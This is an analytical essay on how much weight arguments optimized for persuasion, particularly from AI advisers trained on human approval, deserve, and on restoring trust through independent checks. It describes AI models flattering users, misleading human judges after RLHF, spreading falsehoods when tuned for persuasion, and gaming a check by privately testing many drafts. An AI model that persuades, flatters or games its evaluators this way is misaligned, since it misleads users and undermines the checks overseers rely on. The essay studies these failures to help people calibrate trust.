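# Independent checks on arguments built to persuade, and why moral arguments have so few

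## How can an argument's origin count against it?

A persuasion-optimized argument is one that a person has selected, or a training process has shaped, for how well it convinces an audience. Examples include advertising copy, a defense lawyer's closing speech, and many answers from AI systems, since developers train those systems partly on whether people like what they read. Such an argument may well be sound, and there may have been no intent to deceive. But it would probably have sounded convincing even if its conclusion were false, so a reader who knows how it was produced has some reason to discount it.

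Philosophers have long asked whether the source of a belief can count against it. Much of the recent work concerns moral and religious beliefs. Some philosophers hold that if evolution or upbringing would have given people these beliefs whether or not they were true, people who learn this lose a reason to keep them. Similar reasoning applies to individual arguments.

Suppose a developer uses human approval to train an AI adviser, a chatbot that people consult on difficult questions. People compare pairs of answers, and the training reinforces the kind they prefer. A reader asks the adviser a question and gets a long argument for a surprising conclusion. Beforehand, the reader's credence in that conclusion was 10%, meaning they gave it one chance in ten of being true. They read the whole argument, find no mistake and feel inclined to accept the conclusion. Then they remember how the developer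 trained the adviser. The persuader here is the adviser together with its training. The term covers any person, AI system or training process that produces an argument.

### Process debunking

The philosopher Shaun Nichols uses the name process debunking for an attempt to undermine a belief by showing that a defective process produced it. The defect in question is that the process does not track the truth. For the reader and the adviser, the reasoning runs as follows:

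1. The argument convinces the reader because of process X, here training on human approval.
2. Process X would produce convincing arguments for this conclusion whether or not it were true.
3. So the fact that the reader feels convinced is little reason to believe the conclusion.

*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) gives the general pattern of a debunking argument. The causal premise is that a certain process explains a belief, and the epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth. Kahane's simplest example is a person who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Once they realize that the coin determined their belief, they can no longer justifiably hold it.

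Logic courses usually warn against this kind of reasoning as the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its source. For example, one medical hypothesis traces Karl Marx's views on alienation to a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if the hypothesis is right, it would be absurd to reject Marx's claims without looking at his reasons. Similarly, Einstein might never have taken up physics had he been a better musician, but that doesn't discredit the theory of relativity. Kahane therefore sets a demanding condition on the causal premise, that the off-track process must leave no room for anything that does track the truth.

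McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, goes further and denies that there is any such fallacy. If someone draws a marble from an urn and then learns that 90% of the marbles in it are white, they have good reason to think theirs is white before they look. Learning that a source of beliefs is right 90% of the time similarly gives good reason to think a belief from that source is true. He accepts that origins are sometimes irrelevant, and his rule is that an off-track origin can remove support for a belief only where the cause of the belief is also the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé is said to have arrived at the ring shape of benzene through a dream of a snake eating its own tail, and later confirmed the idea by experiment. The dream caused the belief, but the experiments were the evidence for it, so learning about the dream takes no evidence away.

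The adviser's argument fits that description, since it caused the reader's new belief and is all the evidence the reader has. That evidence lies in the argument's premises and steps, which are as good or as bad as they would be if anyone else had written them, so a reader who could verify all of them unaided could ignore the adviser's training. Few readers can do that with a long argument. They rely on an overall impression that nothing was wrong, and training on approval rewards arguments that create that impression. Kahane's distinction between whether a belief *is* justified and whether it *could be* helps here, because an argument may contain good reasons that the reader is still not entitled to rely on.

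The claim that the process would convince "whether or not" the conclusion were true could mean only that one can explain the belief without mentioning its truth. Sinclair points out in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* that this minimal reading is too weak to discredit any belief. People justifiably believe that the sun will rise tomorrow, even though tomorrow's sunrise plays no part in explaining why they believe it.

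A better test uses probability. In *Debunking Debunking*, Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) hold that a person loses a justification on learning that it is no more likely to be true if the belief is true than if the belief is false. In one of their examples, Carlos hears that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student. He then finds out that Alice gives every student an A. Bob would have got the same grade whatever his ability, so the grade is no evidence that he is a good student. For the adviser, the question is how much less often it would have produced something this convincing if the conclusion had been false. The reader's conviction has no weight if there is no difference, and keeps more of its weight the larger the difference is.

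### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

In epistemology, a defeater is information that reduces or removes the justification for a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, following the philosopher John Pollock, describes two main kinds. A rebutting defeater counts directly against the claim itself. For example, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but the field's owner tells her that there are no sheep in it. An undercutting defeater removes the support a reason gave to a claim, without showing that the claim is false. For example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, but the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

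Process debunking normally supplies the undercutting kind. The best-known illustration comes from a 2006 passage by the philosopher Richard Joyce, which Sinclair quotes. In it, one pill makes whoever takes it believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and another makes them believe he won. A person who has always believed, correctly, that Napoleon lost discovers that someone once slipped them the first pill. Joyce concludes that the discovery should shake their faith in the belief but does not show the belief to be false.

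The person in this story can easily check this belief by reading a history book. Its author worked from records of the battle, which would be the same if nobody had ever made the pill. After reading it, the person may again believe that Napoleon lost, with roughly the confidence of any other reader, because the belief no longer depends on the pill.

Remembering the adviser's training gives the reader no reason to think the conclusion false. If the discovery removed all of the argument's support, the reader's confidence in the conclusion would return to about 10%, where it started, and it would be a mistake to lower it further out of irritation at nearly being fooled. Kahane makes the general point that undermining a belief does not justify its opposite, and that sometimes a person can debunk both sides of a dispute. A second adviser with the same training could presumably write a good argument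 against the conclusion, and that argument would deserve the same caution.

McBrayer uses a fuel gauge to explain an exception. A driver believes the tank is full because the needle points to "full". If a friend finds that someone has cut the wire between the tank and the gauge, the driver should suspend judgment. But if the friend finds that the factory installed the float the wrong way round, so that the gauge shows "full" when the tank is empty, the driver should conclude that the tank is empty. This second finding both undercuts and rebuts the driver's belief. A persuader could resemble the reversed gauge if it tended to argue convincingly for falsehoods in particular, for example because its owner used it only to defend claims known to be false. In that case the reader's confidence should fall below 10%. Training on approval doesn't imply a general tendency of this sort, and the adviser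 is more like a gauge with a loose wire, which moves with the fuel some of the time.

### How persuasion gets optimized without a deceiver

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, tells a parable about an arguer for hire. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and exactly one contains a diamond. Various signs help indicate which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. An arguer offers to make the case for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favors box B and omits the rest. Every statement on the sheet may be true. But the bidding fixed the conclusion before the arguer considered any of the signs, so its presence on the paper is mainly evidence of who paid more. An honest investigator would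 have listed all the signs for both boxes before writing an estimate at the bottom, so different signs would have led to a different estimate.

Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, has a simpler case that lends itself to arithmetic. A coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and reports, truthfully, that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Taken alone, each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads. What the listener should conclude nevertheless depends on how the speaker chose what to report:

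| How the speaker chose | Probability that the coin favors heads |
|---|---|
| Picked those three flips before looking at the results | about 89% |
| Names three heads at random whenever there are at least three | about 59% |
| Always names every head, so that the other seven were tails | about 6% |

The words and their truth value are the same in each row, but a listener who ignores the speaker's method will be badly wrong in at least two of the cases.

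Training a language model on human approval can favor arguments for their persuasiveness rather than their truth, much as hiring an arguer does, but with no client and no conclusion chosen in advance. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study of AI literacy, participants acted out a simplified version of this training. They saw a ranking of possible responses and selected the higher-ranked one, to experience how such choices reinforce certain kinds of output. According to the study, persuasive responses may be preferred when they are available. This can happen without anyone wanting a false answer, as long as the people or models doing the ranking sometimes prefer an answer for reasons other than its truth.

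Writers on AI safety worry about philosophy in particular. A developer who wants a system to get better at philosophy might have it write arguments, ask professional philosophers to grade them, and reinforce whatever earns high grades. Even if the developer and the philosophers are sincere, the grades record which arguments philosophers find persuasive, because there is no clean way to establish which ones are correct. The training improves the system when the judges can spot bad arguments, but if they share a blind spot, an argument that exploits it earns the same grade as a sound one, and the training reinforces both equally.

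Research on existing systems suggests that approval is not a reliable sign of accuracy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on how chatbots write, describes a comparison in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. In the accompanying experiments, with 2,405 participants, this validation affected how people judged responsibility and whether they intended to repair matters, yet they preferred it. The review also covers an experiment in which researchers trained five models to respond more warmly. On consequential tasks, the warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. Warmth is different from persuasiveness, so this result bears only indirectly on the adviser.

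In other studies, researchers deliberately optimized models for persuasion. PsyPost describes work by Hackenburg, who trained small models to favor persuasive replies. A model running on modest hardware could then persuade as well as a much more advanced system. The most effective technique was to fill the conversation with facts and statistics. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* adds that chatbots that did this were also prone to stating falsehoods. This should worry the reader of a long argument, because its mass of detail makes it both impressive and hard to check.

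Language models can effectively argue people into conspiracy beliefs, as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found. But the same paper also gives a reason why models may be more persuasive when they argue for truths. People tend to respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, and true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them. To the extent that this holds, it is an exaggeration to say that the persuader would convince "whether or not" the conclusion is true, and the adviser's argument keeps some of its force.

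Discounting can also become an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument because someone selected it, which *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against. A person who already knows the best case for their own side cannot assume that more evidence for it is being withheld, and a blue stamp on box B is still evidence about box B. The warning applies less to someone who is new to a question and hears only one side, which is roughly the situation of the adviser's reader.

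If persuasive AI systems become common, the problem will extend well beyond one adviser. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, published in *Philosophy & Technology*, considers AI that is far more persuasive than people but no more reliably truthful. Its main conclusion is that if arguments from such AI were abundant, they would produce "pervasive undercutting defeat", meaning that people would be less entitled to the beliefs they form through argument in general. Even a careful human author could then lose some credibility, because readers might be unable to tell that author's work from the AI's.

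### Independent vindication

An undercutting defeater leaves the question open, so a person who has one can look for support elsewhere. The person who had taken the pill found it in the history book, and Kekulé found it in the experiments. Bourget and Mendelovici imagine a woman whose belief that Gala apples are red was first caused by a random cosmic event, but who is justified because she has since seen many of them. Independent vindication here means regaining credence in a debunked argument, or in its conclusion, through a check whose reliability does not depend on the persuader. Asking the adviser whether it is sure, or asking it for a second argument, would not qualify, because the training that shaped the first argument would also shape the reply.

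Such checks take three main forms. Formal verification translates the argument into a precise logical language so that a simple program can check that each step follows from the ones before it. Where that is impractical, people or AI systems that are weaker than the persuader but more trustworthy can go through the argument themselves, or try to rederive the conclusion by their own reasoning without following the persuader's. The third form ignores the argument and compares its conclusion with evidence that other people gathered separately, as the history book draws on records that have nothing to do with the pill.

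## How much should an argument built to persuade move someone who has read it?

Before looking for an outside check, the reader needs to know how much support the adviser's argument still gives by itself. Bourget and Mendelovici's test, which the example of Bob's grade illustrated, offers a way to work this out. Write P for a claim and J for the justification someone has for believing it. In symbols, J passes the test if:

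p(J | P) > p(J | ¬P)

The left side is the probability of J if the claim P is true, and the right side is J's probability if P is false. The condition is equivalent to a standard definition of evidence, on which J is evidence for P when learning J makes P more probable. So debunking a justification means showing that it was never evidence for the claim.

The test as stated has only two outcomes, but Bourget and Mendelovici favor a graded version. Justification comes in degrees, as evidence does, and a discovery debunks a justification to the degree that it shows the justification is not evidence. The adviser's reader needs the graded version because training on approval probably leaves some connection between what convinces people and what is true.

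For this reader, P is the surprising conclusion. J should be something the reader knows, which here is that the adviser produced an argument for P and that the reader found it convincing after reading all of it.

### Working out the discount

The likelihood ratio is p(J | P) divided by p(J | ¬P). According to Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, a person should multiply their prior odds on a claim by this ratio to get their new odds. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

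Suppose the adviser can produce an argument that convinces this reader 95% of the time when the conclusion is true and 90% of the time when it is false. Of 1,000 surprising conclusions, each with a 10% chance of being true, about 100 are true and 900 are false. The adviser convinces the reader of about 95 of the true ones and 810 of the false ones. Only 95 of the 905 convincing arguments have true conclusions, so a convincing argument should raise the reader's confidence in its conclusion from 10% to about 10.5%.

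A less skilled persuader might be able to argue convincingly for 60% of true conclusions and 10% of false ones. If 100 of 1,000 possible conclusions are true, that gives convincing arguments for 60 true conclusions and 90 false ones. A reader who sees one of these arguments should raise their confidence in its conclusion from 10% to 40%.

| Persuader | Convinces when the conclusion is true | Convinces when it is false | Likelihood ratio | Credence after a convincing argument | Credence after an unconvincing one |
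|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Clumsy | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% | 4.7% |

This is why a hired arguer's case is usually weak evidence, but not worthless. Arguing convincingly for a falsehood tends to be harder than arguing for a truth. A lawyer whose client claims to have been in Lyon on the day of the crime will find hotel bills and witnesses more easily if the client was there. The last column shows that a persuader's failures are informative too. If an adviser that can make almost anything sound convincing makes a poor case, the reader should roughly halve their credence in its conclusion.

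The false-pass rate is the probability that a check accepts a false claim or a bad argument. Here the check is the reader's own reading of the argument, and its false-pass rate is 90% with the skilled persuader and 10% with the clumsy one. This rate limits how far a convincing argument should move the reader, because the likelihood ratio can't exceed one divided by the false-pass rate, even if the persuader always succeeds with true conclusions. At a false-pass rate of 90%, such a persuader could raise the reader's confidence only from 10% to 11%. To get from 10% to even odds, the reader needs a likelihood ratio of 9, which requires a false-pass rate of no more than about 11%.

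It may seem odd that the better persuader gives the weaker evidence. One way it can happen is through search. Suppose a single draft of an argument would convince the reader 20% of the time if the conclusion were true and 5% of the time if it were false. That is a ratio of 4, which would take the reader from 10% to 31%. But suppose the persuader writes many drafts and shows the reader only one that will work, if there is one. If each draft succeeds or fails independently of the others, the figures change as follows:

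| Drafts written | A draft works when the conclusion is true | A draft works when it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 4 | 31% |
| 20 | 99% | 64% | 1.5 | 15% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 1.01 | 10% |

The decline would be slower in practice, because real drafts resemble one another and no persuader can predict perfectly which one will work. But the search itself is realistic. In one of the experiments described below, a system generated at least 12 possible replies at every turn of a conversation, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

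Greater skill can strengthen the evidence an argument provides. If a persuader convinces a reader of 30% of truths and 10% of falsehoods, being convinced should raise the reader's confidence in a claim from, say, 10% to 25%. If the persuader then learns to find sound arguments it used to miss, and its success rises to 60% with truths but stays at 10% with falsehoods, the reader's confidence should rise to 40% instead. Greater skill weakens the evidence when it raises success with falsehoods by a larger factor than success with truths, which is bound to happen once success with truths nears its limit.

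### Does reading the argument make its source irrelevant?

A serious objection is that this calculation treats the reader's conviction only as evidence that a convincing argument exists, when the reader has the argument itself. If they discount it because of who produced it, they seem to commit the genetic fallacy after all.

Yudkowsky gives a precise form of this objection in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In his example, Barry is a famous geologist and Charles is a fourteen-year-old delinquent. If each makes a surprising claim about rocks and offers no reasons, a listener has good reason to trust Barry more. But if both then make full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out, Barry has a minor advantage at best.

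The explanation is a relation called screening off. Suppose a sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and the sidewalk is slippery 90% of the time when it is running. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9% probability to a slippery sidewalk. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should give 90%, and should stay at 90% if they also learn that it is night. Night matters only through the sprinkler, so knowing about the sprinkler screens it off. In Yudkowsky's picture, the truth of a claim tends to give rise to good arguments, and good arguments lead experts to believe the claim. Once a listener knows how good the argument is, the expert's belief adds nothing:

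P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

A disreputable source should also stop mattering once there is independent evidence, as Kekulé's dream did once he had his experiments. But the philosopher Maarten Boudry points out in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that many beliefs lack support as solid as a mathematical proof, and that the origin of such beliefs is often very informative.

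The equation holds only for a listener who knows how good the argument is. Yudkowsky says this himself, remarking that technical arguments are "just impressive noises" to someone who can't follow them. He also concedes that nobody can stop relying on authority completely, because good authorities are more likely to know of any counterevidence. Hearing the evidence a lesser authority considered doesn't make up for what that authority missed. This matters a great deal for an argument selected to persuade, because even the most careful reading won't find what the selection left out, as with the signs missing from the hired arguer's sheet.

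The adviser's reader knows only how good the argument *seems*, which depends partly on how good it is and partly on how well it fits the mistakes this reader tends to make. In another example from Yudkowsky's essay, two dice land independently, but someone who knows that they add up to seven can infer from a six on one that the other shows a one. The reader's conviction is like the total. Once the argument has convinced them, learning that its source is good at exploiting their mistakes makes it less likely that sound reasoning convinced them, so the source stays relevant even after they have read the argument.

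No one has to intend this, as in the example of philosophers grading arguments. If readers seldom notice when a key word changes meaning between the third page and the twentieth, arguments with such shifts will become more common over many rounds of training.

A defender of the objection can draw on *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (2009), in which Weatherson rejects the view that a person's judgment about what their evidence shows takes the place of that evidence. In one of his cases, which comes from the philosopher David Christensen, a person correctly deduces a conclusion from things they know, and then hears that someone has given them a drug that badly impairs logical reasoning. Christensen thinks this news counts against the conclusion. Weatherson answers that the person still has the premises, which still entail the conclusion. The drug could take that support away only if the person's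 only evidence had been their own judgment. Similarly, he sees a great difference between taking a pill that produces a belief and reasoning one's way to it, because someone who has reasoned can defend the belief and knows when they would give it up.

Weatherson may well be right about what the evidence supports, but the reader can't use that to decide what to do. A person on the drug who reasoned correctly may feel just as sure as one who slipped, and neither can tell by introspection which they are. Similarly, a reader who accepted every argument from the skilled persuader that survived a careful reading would accept 905 of 1,000 conclusions, 810 of them false. Some of those arguments would be sound, but the reader would still do better to discount them all until they could tell which.

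Readers need not discount every part of the argument equally. They can check a line of algebra on paper, with almost no need to trust its author. Yudkowsky reports finding a minor error in a book by E. T. Jaynes, a much greater authority on probability, "because algebra trumps authority". The source matters more for a claim that two cases are alike in the relevant way, or that nothing important has been left out.

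Even approving every step separately may not be enough when the steps are only probable. In another of Bourget and Mendelovici's examples, Ariadne learns that Vera got an A+ in Fred's class. She infers that Vera is a good student, and therefore that Excellent University will admit her to its graduate program. Then Ariadne finds out that Fred has a say in admissions there and tends to block his best students. The grade is still a reason to think Vera is a good student, and being a good student is still a reason to expect admission, but the grade is no longer a reason to expect admission. In a long argument, too, each step can support the next while the first gives no support to the last.

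### Do persuasive AI systems favor the truth?

Researchers can measure the two rates in the calculation using questions with known answers. They assign persuaders at random to argue for the right or the wrong answer and count how often each side succeeds.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, measured persuasion toward right and wrong answers on a ten-question quiz. Participants earned money for correct answers while chatting with a persuader, which was either another person, paid for success, or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the assigned answer was right, participants chose it 89% of the time with Claude and 85% with human persuaders. When it was wrong, they chose it 46% and 35% of the time. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 for Claude and 2.4 for humans.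 Claude's is lower because its lead over humans was bigger with wrong answers. Both ratios probably overstate how much evidence a persuader's success provides, because they count people who would have chosen the assigned answer anyway, and people who know something about the subject choose right answers more often.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, avoided this problem by looking at conversations in which the participant started out disagreeing. Across four experiments, participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them, for up to five minutes each, with an advisor instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the fourth experiment, the advisor was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. On the final question, people persuaded 65% of their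 partners when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. In the pooled conversations with language models from all four experiments, on questions where the advisor's record couldn't distort the comparison, they were 81% and 71%.

| Persuader | Success with truths | Success with falsehoods | Likelihood ratio | Would move a 10% credence to |
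|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans, Liu and colleagues | 85% | 35% | 2.4 | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Liu and colleagues | 89% | 46% | 1.9 | 18% |
| Humans, Jones and colleagues | 65% | 33% | 2.0 | 18% |
| GPT-5, Jones and colleagues | 78% | 63% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Language models, pooled, Jones and colleagues | 81% | 71% | 1.1 | 11% |

The last column only illustrates the sizes involved, since quiz questions are not much like the adviser's surprising conclusion. Still, in both studies the AI was more persuasive than people were, and its arguments were weaker evidence for their conclusions. The gap between truths and falsehoods was smaller for GPT-5 than for people, though Jones and colleagues could not rule out chance as the reason. They do point to an earlier study by Khan and colleagues in which better debaters also had less of an advantage when arguing for the truth.

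The advantage of truth depended heavily on how confident people were. In the first experiment, participants were close to guessing on the final question, and the advisor did no better with truths than with falsehoods (76% against 82%, a difference that could easily be chance). In the pooled data, the estimated advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their answer and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. The researchers estimated that a model would persuade 60% of confident people who were right and 77% of confident people who were wrong. A reader who gives a conclusion only a 10% chance of being true is fairly close to that position. If the argument persuaded them, those two rates would raise that chance to about 12%.

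Part of the advantage came from persuaders giving up. Language models abandoned their assigned position in 8% of the conversations in which they defended a falsehood, and in one of the 1,467 in which they defended the truth. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and models assigned to argue for day 5 conceded more than half the time. Some falsehoods are evidently hard to defend because anyone can do the arithmetic. But GPT-5, the newer of the two models in these experiments, never conceded in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then dropped the sourdough question and others like it.

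Sincerity also mattered among the human persuaders. When people had to argue against the answer they had given themselves, they won 74% of the time if the answer they defended was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the rates were closer, at 56% and 43%. People may be bad at defending what they think is false. The adviser's reader can't count on this weakness to expose a misleading argument, because training on approval can produce one without any intention to mislead.

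Other experiments found no clear advantage for truth in the average change of opinion. In a revised version of the conspiracy study mentioned earlier, a language model argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*). An automated fact-check rated about 91% of the theories false. In the first experiment, with 1,092 participants and a model stripped of its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracies as somewhat stronger. But changes of 40 points or more were more than twice as common when the model argued against the theory.

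When the researchers told a standard model to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracies fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its power to argue against them stayed about the same. A persuasive argument from an adviser under this constraint would be better evidence for its conclusion, because the adviser would fail more often when arguing for falsehoods. But the model still moved people 4.6 points toward conspiracies, so it seems that mostly accurate statements can mislead people if they are chosen to do so.

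Political opinions have no answer key, so experiments on them can't yield a likelihood ratio, but they can show what happens to accuracy when developers optimize for persuasion. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The team then assessed the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims made by the models. When the team gave open models the method described earlier, in which a second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 replies, persuasion rose by 2.3 percentage points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. Instructing models to concentrate on facts and evidence, which was also mentioned earlier, raised persuasion by about as much and often reduced accuracy more. With that instruction,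 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The researchers also estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive settings would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one. The inaccuracy seems more like a by-product of making as many claims as possible than a cause of the persuasion. When the team told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

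### What training on approval does to the people who judge

The adviser's training rewarded approval, which is a less direct target than persuasion. The best-known experiment on whether such training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), leads models to mislead people is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). People judged a model's answers from before and after the training, with three to ten minutes for each. The model's tasks were to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. The training made the model no better at either task, but it raised the rate at which people approved wrong answers by 24.1% on the stories and 18.3% on the programs.

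Later work has weakened this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model had usually received only the beginning of each story. In about 86 to 88% of cases, that was too little to determine the right answer. The automated judge that replaced human feedback during training received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. By their account, the original team replied that limited information is part of a realistic setup. Chandna and colleagues then reran one version of the story task with a newer model, giving both the model and the judge the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's had stayed at around 50%.

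They reran only that one version and did not repeat the part of the study with human evaluators. They also accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their result does suggest that the effect of approval training depends on whether the judge can see if an answer is right. The training rewards correct answers when the judge can see this, but otherwise it teaches the model little except how to sound right. The adviser's judges probably could not easily check a surprising conclusion that takes a long argument to defend.

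Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from experience how far to trust an adviser. Some participants had an adviser that argued for the wrong answer four times in a row. When participants were not told which answers were correct, this adviser persuaded 89% of them on the fifth question, compared with 90% for an adviser that had been right all four times. In the experiment where participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 61% and 95%.

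## What does an independent check restore, and what makes it independent?

A convincing argument from the skilled persuader raises the reader's credence only from 10% to 10.5%. An outside check can raise it much further, either by supporting the conclusion separately or by showing that the argument was good.

*Internalism, phenomenal conservatism, and defeat* (Kelp, 2020) gives an example in which a person can either regain trust in their original evidence or rely on other evidence. The person sees that a colleague's suit is blue, then hears that the coffee they just drank contained a drug that interferes with color vision. This undercuts their reason for thinking the suit is blue. If they find out that whoever told them about the drug was lying, they can trust their eyes again. Kelp calls a discovery like this a defeater defeater. If the story about the drug is true but the colleague has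 told them that the suit is blue, their eyes are still unreliable, but they know the color because the colleague told them.

Suppose the adviser's surprising conclusion is that an old, cheap drug prevents migraines, and a hospital with no connection to the adviser runs a trial and finds that the drug works. The trial gives readers a new reason to believe the conclusion. The debunking is still correct, and the adviser's argument is as doubtful as before, but that doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the drug works.

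Alternatively, a pharmacologist whom the reader trusts might confirm every premise and step of the adviser's argument and find that nothing important is missing. The reader's confidence in the argument would then rest on her work rather than on their own impression that nothing was wrong. Her check would counter the reader's reason for doubting the argument and restore whatever support it originally gave the conclusion, which may still fall well short of proof.

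Bourget and Mendelovici designed their Gala apples example to show that a new ground is enough to justify a belief. The cosmic event that gives the woman, Gabby, her belief also fixes it so firmly that no experience or reasoning can strengthen or weaken it. The red apples she later sees therefore neither cause nor sustain the belief, but they still justify it, even after she learns about the event. The discovery debunks only whatever justification she had from simply finding herself with the belief. On their account, a discovery debunks a belief as a whole only if it leaves the belief with no source of justification.

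Bourget and Mendelovici make the same point with a moral belief. In their example, natural selection, which did not respond to any moral facts, has given Wilma an innate conviction that parents have a moral duty to care for their children, and her upbringing has made the conviction unchangeable. She meets an argument for this duty in a philosophy course and considers it very strong, and she learns in a biology course where her conviction came from. Bourget and Mendelovici judge that her belief is justified despite its origin, because the argument justifies it even though she would hold it without the argument.

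This verdict depends on the example's assumption that the argument is good. A real Wilma would have to assess the argument while unable to doubt its conclusion, so she might well judge it leniently. Gabby's eyesight presumably works the same way whatever she believes about apples, so hers is the clearer case of independent vindication.

Whether a check provides new evidence for the conclusion or tests the argument itself affects what else the reader may believe. After the trial, the reader should accept that the drug works, but still has no good reason to accept the adviser's explanation of *how* it works, or its remark that the same mechanism should help with epilepsy. The pharmacologist's approval of the argument could give the reader reason to accept those claims too.

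The two checks also differ in what a bad result implies. If the pharmacologist finds a fatal mistake, the argument no longer supports the conclusion, and the reader's credence should return to about 10%, or perhaps slightly lower, since a skilled persuader would probably have used a sound argument if one existed. But if a good trial finds no benefit, that is evidence against the conclusion itself, and credence should fall well below 10%.

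### What one check is worth

Suppose a check of the conclusion passes 90% of true conclusions and 5% of false ones. Of the 905 surprising conclusions for which the skilled persuader made a convincing case, 95 were true and 810 were false. The check passes about 86 of the true ones and 41 of the false ones, so a conclusion that passes has about a 68% chance of being true. About 779 fail, of which about 10 are true, so failing lowers the reader's confidence in a conclusion to about 1%.

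Nearly all of this comes from the check. Its likelihood ratio is 18, compared with 1.06 for the reader's own conviction. Someone who had never seen the argument and knew only that its conclusion had passed the check should be 67% confident in it.

The figures change a lot if the persuader can learn what the check responds to. A persuader who can try drafts on the check in private can search through many of them, as in the earlier calculation. If each draft for a false conclusion has an independent 5% chance of passing, 18 drafts are enough to raise the false-pass rate to 60%. The table shows how the reader's credence changes as the false-pass rate rises, with the pass rate for true conclusions held at 90%.

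| False conclusions that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Credence after a pass | Credence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 68% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 35% | 1.4% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 15% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% |

At a false-pass rate of 60%, a pass raises the reader's confidence in a conclusion only to about 15%. Repeated drafts would also help true conclusions pass, but even if they all passed, the figure would be only 16%. The reader still learns a good deal from a failure, because a conclusion that fails even a compromised check is probably false.

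A reader who doesn't know that the persuader has had access to the check will be 68% confident in the conclusion when they should be 15% confident. Even suspecting such access should make the reader much less confident. If they think there is a one in ten chance that the persuader has raised the false-pass rate from 5% to 60%, the average rate is 10.5%, and a pass should raise their confidence only to about 50%.

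The 5% also has to be the rate at which the check passes false conclusions whose arguments have already convinced this reader. A check that catches 95% of ordinary falsehoods may catch far fewer of these, since they have already survived one round of scrutiny.

### Judging a check without trusting the argument

Even when a check's reliability doesn't depend on the persuader, the reader has to judge how reliable it is, and they can mistakenly base that judgment on the argument they are trying to check. If they reason that they have followed every step, that the argument is correct, and that the adviser's training therefore can't have misled them this time, they have accepted the argument again without checking it independently.

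In *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, the philosopher David Christensen (2018) tries to state what is wrong with this. He describes a medical resident who has been awake for 27 hours and works out a drug dose for a patient. The resident knows that people this tired often get doses wrong. It would be irrational for him to dismiss the worry on the grounds that the patient's chart supports his dose, even if it does. Christensen's principle, which he calls Independence, is roughly that when people get evidence about the reliability of their thinking on a question, they should assess that reliability independently of the thinking itself.

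Christensen's *Formulating Independence* suggests that people in this position treat themselves as measuring devices. In a numerical version of the drug example, Alicia is 99% confident of a deduction when she learns about the drug. People who feel this sure while on the drug are wrong 30% of the time. She should ask how often a device in her condition gives a correct reading, and lower her confidence to about 70%. The calculations about the adviser's reader work the same way, with the reader's conviction as the device's reading.

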